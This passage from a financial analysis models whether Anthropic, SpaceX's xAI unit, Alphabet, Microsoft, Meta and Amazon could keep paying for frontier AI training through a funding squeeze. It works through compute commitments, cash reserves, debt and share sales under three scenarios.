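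Anthropic has given only a few dates for the payments. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, and Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* reports that just over $451 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That leaves about $380 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year. The table below shows the payments those two totals imply if payments rise by the same amount each quarter. It also assumes that revenue stays at $68 billion a year, four times the third-quarter figure, and costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter pace of $18 billion a year.

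| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute contracts | 76 | 98 | 120 | 141 |
| Other costs | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Revenue, if flat | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Shortfall | 26 | 48 | 70 | 91 |
| Money left at year-end | 223 | 175 | 105 | 14 |

Flat revenue would therefore fall about $8 billion short of the compute bill alone in 2027. The 2027 result doesn't depend much on the assumed path, because payments over the 12 months to September already slightly exceed $68 billion. The later years are less certain, partly because payments might peak before 2030 when SpaceX's contract ends in 2029.

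The table may also omit some spending. National Law Review (2026) found another $150–175 billion of likely payments that Anthropic excludes from its total because the contracts set no fixed dollar amount. Much of this seems to be for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which suppliers are due to deliver from 2028 to 2031. Spread evenly over those years, these payments would add about $40 billion a year, and the money would run out in early 2030. The published total may also count SpaceX's rent only for the months that Anthropic can't cancel. Keeping that capacity would then cost up to $37 billion more a year, and the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

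### The same three tests

As with OpenAI, the calculations start on 1 January 2027. "Frozen" spending stays at the third-quarter pace of $58 billion a year. "Contracted" spending is the compute bill in the table above plus $18 billion a year of other costs. Amounts are totals for the whole scenario in billions of dollars. Scenario B lasts 12 months and scenario C lasts 24.

| Scenario | Revenue | Spending | Burn | Money left |
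|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, spending frozen | 68 | 58 | −10 | 259 |
| B, spending as contracted | 68 | 94 | 26 | 223 |
| C, spending frozen | 90 | 116 | 26 | 223 |
| C, spending as contracted | 90 | 210 | 120 | 129 |

**Scenario A.** Anthropic passes without raising money, since even if its revenue stayed flat, it would use only about a tenth of its reserves in 2027. More expensive financing would mainly slow its expansion beyond the existing contracts. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued. Selling $40 billion of new shares would dilute existing owners by 3.5% at that value and by almost 7% at half of it. Broadcom has also agreed to accept $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. If Anthropic issued all of them and missed its revenue conditions, the higher interest rate would cost it another $1.7 billion a year.

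In Scenario B, Anthropic passes the 12-month test comfortably while paying every contract in full. OpenAI could last the 12 months only by spending less than it had planned.

In **Scenario C**, Anthropic would use about half of its reserves and still pass. On these figures, it could pay for both years with no revenue. It would finish with only about $15 billion if it also kept the SpaceX capacity at up to $37 billion a year and paid about $40 billion in 2028 for the contracts without fixed amounts. Anthropic would probably cancel the SpaceX contract long before its reserves fell that far, which would leave it with more money but less computing capacity.

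Anthropic cannot realistically freeze its spending, though, because it has already signed contracts to spend more. The frozen rows show what it would save if suppliers agreed to postpone every increase. Anthropic passes without such a delay, which is the main financial difference between the two companies.

### Whether sales will keep growing

Anthropic would need revenue of about $159 billion in 2030 to cover that year's costs without drawing on reserves, or $200 billion if the costs include contracts with no fixed amount. Reaching the lower figure would require growth of just under 25% a year from the third-quarter pace. The investor Michael Burry calculated that revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 for Anthropic to meet its commitments, and by more than 16% a month for a 20% profit margin, according to Asianet Newsable. Growth of 11.6% a month would take revenue from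 $68 billion to about $250 billion in a year, far more than the company needs to pay its bills on time. Sales grew by 47% in the third quarter, or nearly 14% a month, which is fast enough to meet Burry's first target but not his second.

That was still a sharp slowdown from 145% in the second quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz instead blames a run of weak models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing users, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Anthropic says it has had more demand than it had the computing power to serve, so shortages may also have held sales down. In August it also cut off customers who were breaking its rules, and it estimates that they had provided 5–7% of its revenue from January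 to September. Mint thinks they probably included other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. We can't tell these causes apart from one quarter of data, but only saturation would make the table's flat-revenue scenario likely.

Existing customer contracts offer little protection. Anthropic's backlog, the sales customers have already committed to, was $13.8 billion in September. That is about ten weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and a year of compute payments is five times the backlog. Yet customers who could leave have mostly been spending more. By Anthropic's measure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's five largest customers provided around a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, according to Sacra (2026), but 21% in the third quarter.

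Cheaper rivals could reduce Anthropic's revenue even if people use Claude more. Grandhi argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the best closed ones and putting pressure on prices. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 already costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because its price is lower and it is more efficient. If customers paid 40% less for each task, they would need to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. Anthropic says the cut didn't reduce its margins, so cheaper computing may protect its profits. But its minimum payments to suppliers don't fall when Claude becomes more efficient.

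Some large customers could also replace Claude with their own models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy from Anthropic while developing competing models. They could switch some of their internal work first, then encourage their cloud customers to follow.

Cutting research spending in response would be risky. Models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so a pause in new models could soon reduce Anthropic's sales. In Scenario C, Anthropic might save money on training but lose more than the third of its revenue that the scenario assumes.

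### Amazon and Google as owners, suppliers, resellers and rivals

Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. They also supply much of its computing and resell Claude through their clouds. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through those two companies' platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, but that figure also includes Microsoft. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees resellers take.

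A default by Anthropic would directly hurt Google, Broadcom and Amazon. Helping it through a bad year could cost any of them less than letting it fail, which makes a rescue more likely. Google has agreed to cover Anthropic's lease payments at five data centres if Anthropic can't, which supports what amounts to a $35 billion loan, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. Broadcom has given lenders a similar guarantee on a separate $63 billion deal, and UA.News reports that this guarantee could cost it up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA noted that Google's TPU chips would be harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them. Amazon has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, specifically for Anthropic.

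Google, however, could take over some of the capacity that a failing Anthropic gave up, because it uses TPUs for its own models. It would also have one fewer competitor. Google therefore has a stronger interest in keeping the chips in use than in keeping Anthropic independent.

Neither company can simply tell Anthropic what to do. Mint reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and comes with no votes, board seat or observer. The co-founders control just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. The suppliers' influence comes from what they sell. Anthropic warns in its filing that the three big cloud companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it could suffer if they restricted its computing or raised the price. Some of the funding also depends on conditions, such as Amazon's computing milestones. Google and AMD tie part of theirs to Anthropic's leases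 or to bringing their equipment into use. Taking money from these partners therefore tends to commit Anthropic to more of their hardware.

Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that suppliers have the stronger position because so many of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. But the suppliers have to build that capacity, and they are competing with one another for a very large customer. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a supplier that treated it badly could lose future orders to the others. In November Anthropic raised three times as much from the public as from its suppliers, which gives it more freedom to choose its next chips on price and quality.

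A rescue would remove most of that freedom. If Anthropic used up its reserves, it would need one of these partners to postpone payments or provide cash, and its alternatives would be poor. The terms might resemble those of the Broadcom notes, which become more expensive if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions. For now, the reserves keep Anthropic out of that position. It can do without new investors for several years, but it can't train or sell Claude at its present scale without Amazon and Google.

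## What did xAI gain by joining SpaceX?

xAI gained access to far more money than its own sales could justify. It also found a second business, renting data centres to competitors, which now brings in most of its revenue. Its parent, SpaceX, could survive all three scenarios, although B and C would force it to build much less than it plans. It is much less certain that SpaceX would keep training Grok, xAI's model, at the frontier.

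### From start-up to subsidiary

Elon Musk's xAI bought his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX paid mostly in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of the merged company. Musk controlled both companies, so the price doesn't show what an outside buyer would have paid.

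xAI had been spending far more than it earned. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* put its negative free cash flow at $14 billion. SpaceX's satellite-internet business, Starlink, couldn't have covered that. It earned $7.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and spent $4.2 billion of that on satellites and equipment.

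SpaceX could offer xAI its standing with investors, and SpaceX soon needed to use that standing. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Capital spending in the second quarter was $18.4 billion, more than the cash it had left.

In June SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each. It planned to raise $75 billion, but the banks running the sale used an option to buy more shares. SpaceX (2026) reported net proceeds of $85.7 billion. Later that month it sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of just under 5.9%, with the first repayment due in 2031. SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities and $39.4 billion of debt and finance leases. That quarter, 86% of its capital spending went to AI.

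### Renting to rivals

The table gives the AI segment's results in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Operating result | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

Most of the third-quarter revenue came from renting out computing capacity (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). New rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Without them, the segment's revenue would have been just under $1 billion, including $367 million from advertising.

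SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because xAI had struggled to use it. xAI planned to train its largest models by linking three data-centre sites, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, but signals took too long to travel between them. The oldest site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. xAI reportedly used about 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, while rival labs used about 40% of theirs. Demand for Grok was also weak. Monthly downloads of the app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, though a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure.

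In May 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The deal has since been extended several times, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should be in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that the contracts' $120.5 billion total is a maximum. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the contracts once their fixed periods finish in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could lose the first by about the end of April and the second by about the end of June.

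SpaceX already depends heavily on Anthropic. SpaceX's third-quarter filing attributes 34.5% of group revenue to an unnamed company, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. At the full fee, Anthropic would pay $37 billion a year, more than the whole segment would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

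Google, the other large tenant, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, and it can also leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period (Heffernan, *SpaceX*). In June, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from its rental agreements, counting only the periods that neither side could cancel. The Anthropic and Google contracts alone were then worth about $75 billion if they ran to the end, so less than a fifth of their full value was firm.

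If Anthropic ran short of money, SpaceX would probably be one of the first suppliers it dropped. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts, but no contract guarantees either. SpaceX could quickly find another tenant while computing is scarce, but in a funding squeeze the AI developers it turned to would also be cutting back.

### What is left for Grok

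IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that SpaceX told investors it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its tenants. But SpaceX has not disclosed how much capacity it reserves for Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*.

Judging by the rents, SpaceX leases out roughly 500,000–700,000 chips. Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip. At that price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 chips. Anthropic's first contract, which included older chips, cost at most $5,700 a month per chip, and at that price it would get about 550,000. The rest of the total is rented by Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer that pays $150 million a month. SpaceX expected to have 1.2–1.4 million chips by the end of December, according to the figures in Hardwareluxx's *Leasing-Vereinbarung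 für 40 Milliarden US-Dollar an KI-Hardware*, so it probably has at least half a million left for Grok, its other products and any undisclosed tenants.

So a lack of chips is unlikely to stop SpaceX from training a frontier model. The larger obstacle is the rent it gives up by using the chips itself. At Google's price, setting aside 100,000 chips for Grok would cost SpaceX about $10 billion a year in lost rent.

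To improve Grok, SpaceX also agreed in June to acquire Cursor, a start-up whose AI tool helps programmers write code, for $60 billion in SpaceX stock, according to Invezz's *SpaceX agrees to acquire AI startup Cursor in $60B deal* (2026). Paying in shares used no cash but diluted existing owners by about 3% at the IPO price. SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together, and SpaceX released it in July. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, read the deal as an admission that xAI was behind. That may be right, but SpaceX would have had little reason to spend $60 billion on Cursor if it were content to live on rental income.

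### The Apollo lease

In October SpaceX arranged to lease about $40 billion of Nvidia chips and servers from an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The affiliate will buy the equipment, and each lease will run for a little over five years from delivery, according to Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*. Deliveries should begin in the first half of 2027. Musk announced that the financing had "closed", but SpaceX's filing described a binding commitment to sign a lease and warned that the deal might still fall through, as Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026) noted.

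SpaceX will make its lease payments quarterly, in advance. Each payment covers a twentieth of the equipment's cost plus interest on the remainder, so with all the equipment in place SpaceX would owe $8 billion a year before interest. At 6%, interest would add about $6 billion over the life of the leases. SpaceX would owe these payments for five years, even though its biggest tenants can leave in three months. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, says its AI infrastructure earns back its cost in less than a year. If he's right, the five-year commitment is a problem only if tenants leave early, but earning back the cost that quickly depends on rents staying high.

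Musk claimed that debt markets had closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He competes with those companies, so he had an interest in saying so. But the Apollo deal does show that joining SpaceX let lenders look to Starlink and the rocket business for repayment, as well as to Grok.

### The three scenarios

Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* put SpaceX's net cash at $51 billion at the end of September. If its debt hadn't changed since June, SpaceX had about $90 billion in cash and securities. It expected to spend $35–40 billion on equipment in the fourth quarter. If its operations brought in $9.6 billion, as they did in the third, it would start 2027 with about $62 billion. This estimate leaves out bank credit, the Apollo lease, and the $32 billion of chip debt that SpaceX raised in November, which may be part of the Apollo financing.

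In the table, "frozen" means capital spending stays at the third-quarter pace of $78 billion a year, including $66 billion for AI. Spending also includes $2.5 billion a year of debt and lease repayments. Amounts are totals for the whole scenario, in billions of dollars.

| Scenario | Cash from operations | Spending | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, spending frozen | 38 | 81 | 19 |
| B, fourth-quarter pace | 38 | 153 | None after 6–7 months |
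| C, spending frozen | 57 | 162 | None after 14 months |
| C, no new AI equipment | 57 | 31 | 88 |
| C, no new AI equipment, Anthropic leaves | 37 | 31 | 68 |

SpaceX passes Scenario A, but it would have to raise money while the markets were open. Hargreaves Lansdown expects it to need more cash within six months. Selling $40 billion of shares would dilute existing owners by about 2% at the IPO price and by just over 4% at half that price. But $40 billion wouldn't pay for much of Musk's plan to add 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, which would cost $300–500 billion at Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt.

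In Scenario B, SpaceX lasts the year if it holds spending at the third-quarter pace, but not if it spends at the pace it planned for the fourth. The scenario is somewhat pessimistic for SpaceX because it leaves out the Google contract, which began in October, and the increase in Anthropic's rent. But cash from operations was unusually high compared with the third-quarter operating profit of $2.8 billion. Depreciation explains much of the gap, though some of it may come from the timing of payments and not recur.

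Scenario C removes about $10 billion a year of AI revenue, and the table includes no matching fall in costs. SpaceX would pass if it cut AI capital spending by about a third, to $44 billion a year. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about $20 billion a year, twice the loss in Scenario C, and would have to cut AI capital spending by about half. Rent on the Apollo equipment could take up to another $20 billion over the two years, which SpaceX could still afford if it cut AI capital spending further. How quickly it could cut depends on what equipment it has already ordered. Committees at SpaceX and Tesla are also considering a merger, which would change all of these figures.

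SpaceX's position is therefore stronger than OpenAI's but different from Anthropic's. Anthropic can pay for everything it has signed, up to and including Scenario C, while SpaceX has to stop much of its building. But most of that building is still only planned, and SpaceX could shrink its AI business to the data centres it already owns and still have rockets and satellites to sell.

### A company can survive without its frontier programme

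A company survives a squeeze if it can keep paying its bills, but its frontier programme survives only if the company keeps committing enough staff and computing to train models nearly as capable as the best available. A programme can fade without anyone closing it if each new model falls a little further behind its rivals. It could also outlive its company if a buyer took it over and kept it going.

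SpaceX would be tempted to drop Grok in a squeeze. The AI segment spent $2.2 billion on research and development in the second quarter, or almost $9 billion a year, so ending that work could save nearly as much as Scenario C takes away. The cash saving would be smaller, because research costs probably include depreciation on chips SpaceX has already bought. SpaceX could also try to rent out the chips Grok had been using.

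Musk has already pushed staff toward selling compute. In August he renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told employees that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which drew on New York Times reporting. In November the head of the AI division told staff they were falling behind Anthropic. SpaceX's research spending in the second quarter was already less than half of OpenAI's average quarterly spending in 2025.

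Other changes suggest that SpaceX is trying to concentrate on Grok rather than abandon it. It ended its AI companions project in September, broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November, and moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities. The rental contracts also make it easier to change course, because SpaceX can give the same 90 days' notice to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

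A squeeze could make Grok cheaper to train. If tenants left and nobody replaced them, SpaceX could use the chips they had rented without losing any rent, and would mainly have to pay for power and researchers. But it would have less cash, while Google could still fund new chips from advertising. In Scenario B, SpaceX could afford to continue at roughly its present scale. In Scenario C, Grok would more likely survive as a product but fall behind the leading models, unless Musk chose to use chips for Grok instead of renting them out.

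Shareholders could do little to change that choice, because Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the IPO. Whether investors preferred the rent or had bought shares for the AI, they couldn't force him to give up Grok or keep it.

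## Could Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon keep paying, and would they?

All four companies could keep training frontier models for two years without raising new money, although Amazon would have to cut its data-centre building by about half. Meta could hold its spending steady but could not afford the expansion analysts expect. The companies differ more in how much they need their own frontier model than in whether they could pay for one. Google has the strongest reasons to keep training one, while Microsoft and Amazon could stop and still make money selling other companies' models.

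### What the accounts show

Investors used to call these companies cash-rich because they had so much free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on buildings and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft still had any. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | 58.0 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
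| Capital spending | 51.4 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 77.3 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | 18.6 | −2.1 | −34.9 |
| Cash and securities | 265.1 | — | 82.5 | About 90 |
| Debt | At least 107 | — | 80.9 | At least 164 |

Meta's figures come from Meta (2026), except its debt, which Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) took from the company's quarterly filing. Alphabet's results come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026), and Amazon's from Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and its $39.4 billion of cash spending on property and equipment from Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Together, these two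 figures imply that Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion.

Some of the balances are estimates. Amazon's latest balance sheet, from March, showed $87 billion of cash, according to Zawya's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026). Since then it has raised about $62 billion from two large bond sales and promised OpenAI $15 billion upfront, and it burned $42 billion over the 12 months to September. The debt figures for Alphabet and Amazon start from the March balances, add the largest bond sales since then and subtract scheduled repayments, so they are probably too low. The gaps in Microsoft's figures matter less because it takes in more than it spends and doesn't need its reserves.

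A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's includes a $5.2 billion payment for a 2018 European Commission fine, without which the company would have burned $3.9 billion. Microsoft's looks slightly better than it should because some data-centre capacity arrived late, which pushed spending into later months. Even so, Microsoft expects positive cash flow for its financial year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Amazon's position worsened fastest. Its cash burn over the previous 12 months rose from $7.6 billion in June to $42.4 billion in September, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

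At the end of September, Anthropic held roughly $50 billion more in cash and short-term investments than Meta. But Meta still has more options. Its advertising business brings in far more than it costs to run, so Meta can refill its reserves by building less.

### Why cash-rich companies borrowed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, mainly because data centres now take almost everything they earn. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the four companies and Oracle to spend about $750 billion on capital projects in 2026 and bring in roughly $778 billion from operations. That would leave the five companies about $28 billion for dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions and stakes in AI labs.

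Microsoft had little need to join in, and it repaid $4.85 billion of debt in the third quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*.

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter, over four times what it burned. It plans to spend significantly more in 2027, so it was probably raising money while investors were still willing to provide it. Companies that borrow early can also choose when to repay. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February, and Meta's bonds ran for five to 40 years (Reuters, *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale*, 2025). Little of that debt would fall due during a short squeeze, although the chips it pays for will wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

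Debt is also still cheap for companies this profitable. The four companies and Oracle paid just over $10 billion in interest in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech piles on $350 billion in debt* (2026). Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) noted that Amazon's interest bill more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion in the third quarter. That was only 6% of its operating profit.

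Investors have become less eager to lend to hyperscalers. In February they offered to buy nearly five times as many hyperscaler bonds as were on sale, but by July they offered to buy less than twice as many. Of 91 bonds issued in 2026 that Reuters examined, 78 had lost value by late July. The companies still paid only slightly more to borrow. The typical margin over government debt on their five- to seven-year bonds rose from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

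Goldman expects the five companies to issue $400 billion of bonds in 2027. If they had to pay one percentage point more interest on all of it, it would cost them an extra $4 billion a year. The greater danger is that lenders won't want another $400 billion of the same companies' debt at any reasonable price.

### Meta's share sale

Meta announced in October 2026 that it would try to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, including about $35 billion straight away. NDTV Profit's *Meta Seeks Up To $95 Billion In Equity To Fund AI Spending* reports that $22.5 billion of the initial $35 billion would come from ordinary shares, and the rest from preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. Meta would sell the other $60 billion gradually on the open market, but only after a new class of shares starts trading in early 2027. If a squeeze began in January, Meta might never get most of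 the money.

The company had good reason to want money it would not have to repay. Its debt was almost as large as its cash, and it had just reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade. In August it had also agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle lawsuits by state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health.

Meta's future bills were growing much faster than its debt. At the end of March, it had $183 billion of leases that had yet to start and $238 billion of other contracts that it couldn't cancel, a total of $421 billion, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly accounts. By October, Reuters put its total commitments at about $825 billion. If the two totals count the same things, Meta's commitments almost doubled in six months. Some of the leases last 30 years, so the yearly payments are much smaller than the total suggests,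 but Meta will owe them even if its AI products fail.

Mint's *Meta Platform seeks to raise $95 billion through stock offering* reports that Meta intends to pay for its expansion with a mix of operating cash, highly rated debt, partnerships and shares. Selling shares instead of borrowing now helps Meta borrow later, because lenders look at how much a company already owes. Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion when it announced the offering, so selling the full $95 billion would dilute existing owners by about 5%. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would lose very little control, because the new class of shares has no votes.

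Like Meta, Alphabet has asked shareholders for money, expanding its share offerings to $84.75 billion earlier in the year. Meta's sale included some circular financing, with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom offering to buy up to $5 billion of the shares.

### What a failing lab would cost them

Microsoft has the most to lose if OpenAI fails. Its agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of its sales, up from around 7% in the year to June, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft*. OpenAI's entire revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so it had to use investors' money to pay its other bills.

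The labs also account for a large part of the cloud companies' backlogs. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion in September, about $285 billion more than a year earlier. OpenAI made a very large commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud during that year, and Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. If the two labs accounted for the whole increase, they would owe about 42% of the backlog. Their real share could be higher, because OpenAI also had older contracts, or lower, because other customers signed new ones. Freedom Bunker points out that the backlog stopped growing in the third quarter and new bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, so Microsoft would struggle to replace a large customer quickly.

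Google's cloud backlog was $561 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google, which would be about a fifth of that backlog if Google counts the whole contract.

Amazon depends on both labs. OpenAI has promised it $138 billion and Anthropic at least $110 billion. Spread evenly over eight years for OpenAI and ten for Anthropic, that comes to about $28 billion a year. This is about 15% of current annual sales at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which are $184 billion according to Amazon (2026).

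Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in the labs, and writing those stakes down would hurt their share prices without stopping them from paying their bills. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter. Its second-quarter profit of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from Anthropic. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon would have to report enormous losses, but these would use no cash, like Anthropic's own fair-value charges. The same is true of write-downs on Google's stake in Anthropic and on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which Xataka values at about $135 billion.

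Empty data centres would be expensive for the cloud providers, because in a general squeeze they would have as much trouble as SpaceX finding new customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could use some of the spare machines for their own models. Meta would lose almost nothing, since it sells little computing. It might benefit, because it rents capacity from AWS and could ask for a lower price.

Oracle is in a much weaker position. It builds data centres for companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, but doesn't compete to train them itself. In March it had $131 billion of debt and only $38 billion in cash. In July S&P cut its credit rating to the lowest level that still counts as investment grade. One more cut would reduce its rating to junk, and many bond funds can't buy junk-rated debt. Oracle has since promised to raise no more than another $20 billion for AI through its 2030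 financial year, so it needs its customers to pay for most of what it builds. In Scenario B it would probably survive if OpenAI paid on time. If OpenAI asked to postpone its payments, as it might in Scenario C, Oracle would need its own lenders to let it postpone payments too.

### The three scenarios

In the table below, "planned" spending is 37% above each company's 2026 forecast, roughly the increase analysts expect for the four together in 2027. "Frozen" spending stays at the third-quarter pace. Amounts are in billions of dollars and show the money left at the end of each scenario, except for Microsoft, where they show how much its cash would rise or fall.

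| | B, frozen | B, planned | C, frozen | C, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 249 | 181 | 152 | 15 |
| Microsoft (change) | +74 | −1 | +60 | −90 |
| Meta | 74 | 22 | 65 | None after 16 months |
| Amazon | None after 8 months | None after 8 months | None after 5 months | None after 6 months |

The calculations start on 1 January 2027 with September's cash, assuming that money raised in the last quarter of 2026 roughly covered what the companies burned. They leave out dividends, share buybacks, debt repayments and Alphabet's fine. In Scenario C, each cloud company loses a third of all its cloud revenue and its costs don't fall. This is harsher than the scenario requires, because much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI.

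All four pass Scenario A. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could pay somewhat higher financing costs without changing much. Higher rates would affect Amazon more because, at its third-quarter pace, it needs about $140 billion a year in outside financing.

Alphabet also passes Scenarios B and C, even if it expands as planned. One investor told Reuters that capital spending of $300 billion in 2027 could scare the market. Alphabet could pay for that in Scenario B and have about $155 billion left.

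Microsoft passes B while barely touching its reserves. To avoid using them in C, it would have to cut planned spending by about a fifth. The test assumes that Microsoft loses $44 billion of cloud revenue a year, slightly more than OpenAI currently pays it, so Microsoft could also cope with OpenAI's failure. Bond investors seem to agree, as insurance against default costs less for Microsoft than for any other large technology company, according to Truist analysts.

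Meta would survive both scenarios B and C if it froze spending. If it kept expanding, it would survive B but run out of money after 16 months of C. The $35 billion it tried to raise in October would extend that to about 23 months, not counting any payments under the legal settlement. A collapse in AI sales would barely affect Meta directly, because it has so few.

Amazon would have to build less in both B and C. In the third quarter it was already spending at a rate of $309 billion a year, slightly above the planned figure for 2027. To last the 12 months of B, it would need to cut that by about $50 billion. In C it would have to cut it by half, to about $153 billion a year. That is still about a third more than the roughly $116 billion it spent in the 12 months to September 2025. It could also try to sell its stake in Anthropic, though buyers would be hard to find in a squeeze.

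None of these cuts would require a company to stop training models. Alphabet's central costs, mainly for AI research, produced a loss of $7.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). At that rate the loss would be about $31 billion a year, compared with $206 billion for new buildings and equipment, so Alphabet could postpone many data centres before it had to close a research team.

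### Who needs a frontier model

Google needs a frontier model to protect its main business, search advertising, because people increasingly ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, and its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed part of the slowdown in search advertising on people using AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. If Google stopped improving its models, it would risk losing those users to a competitor.

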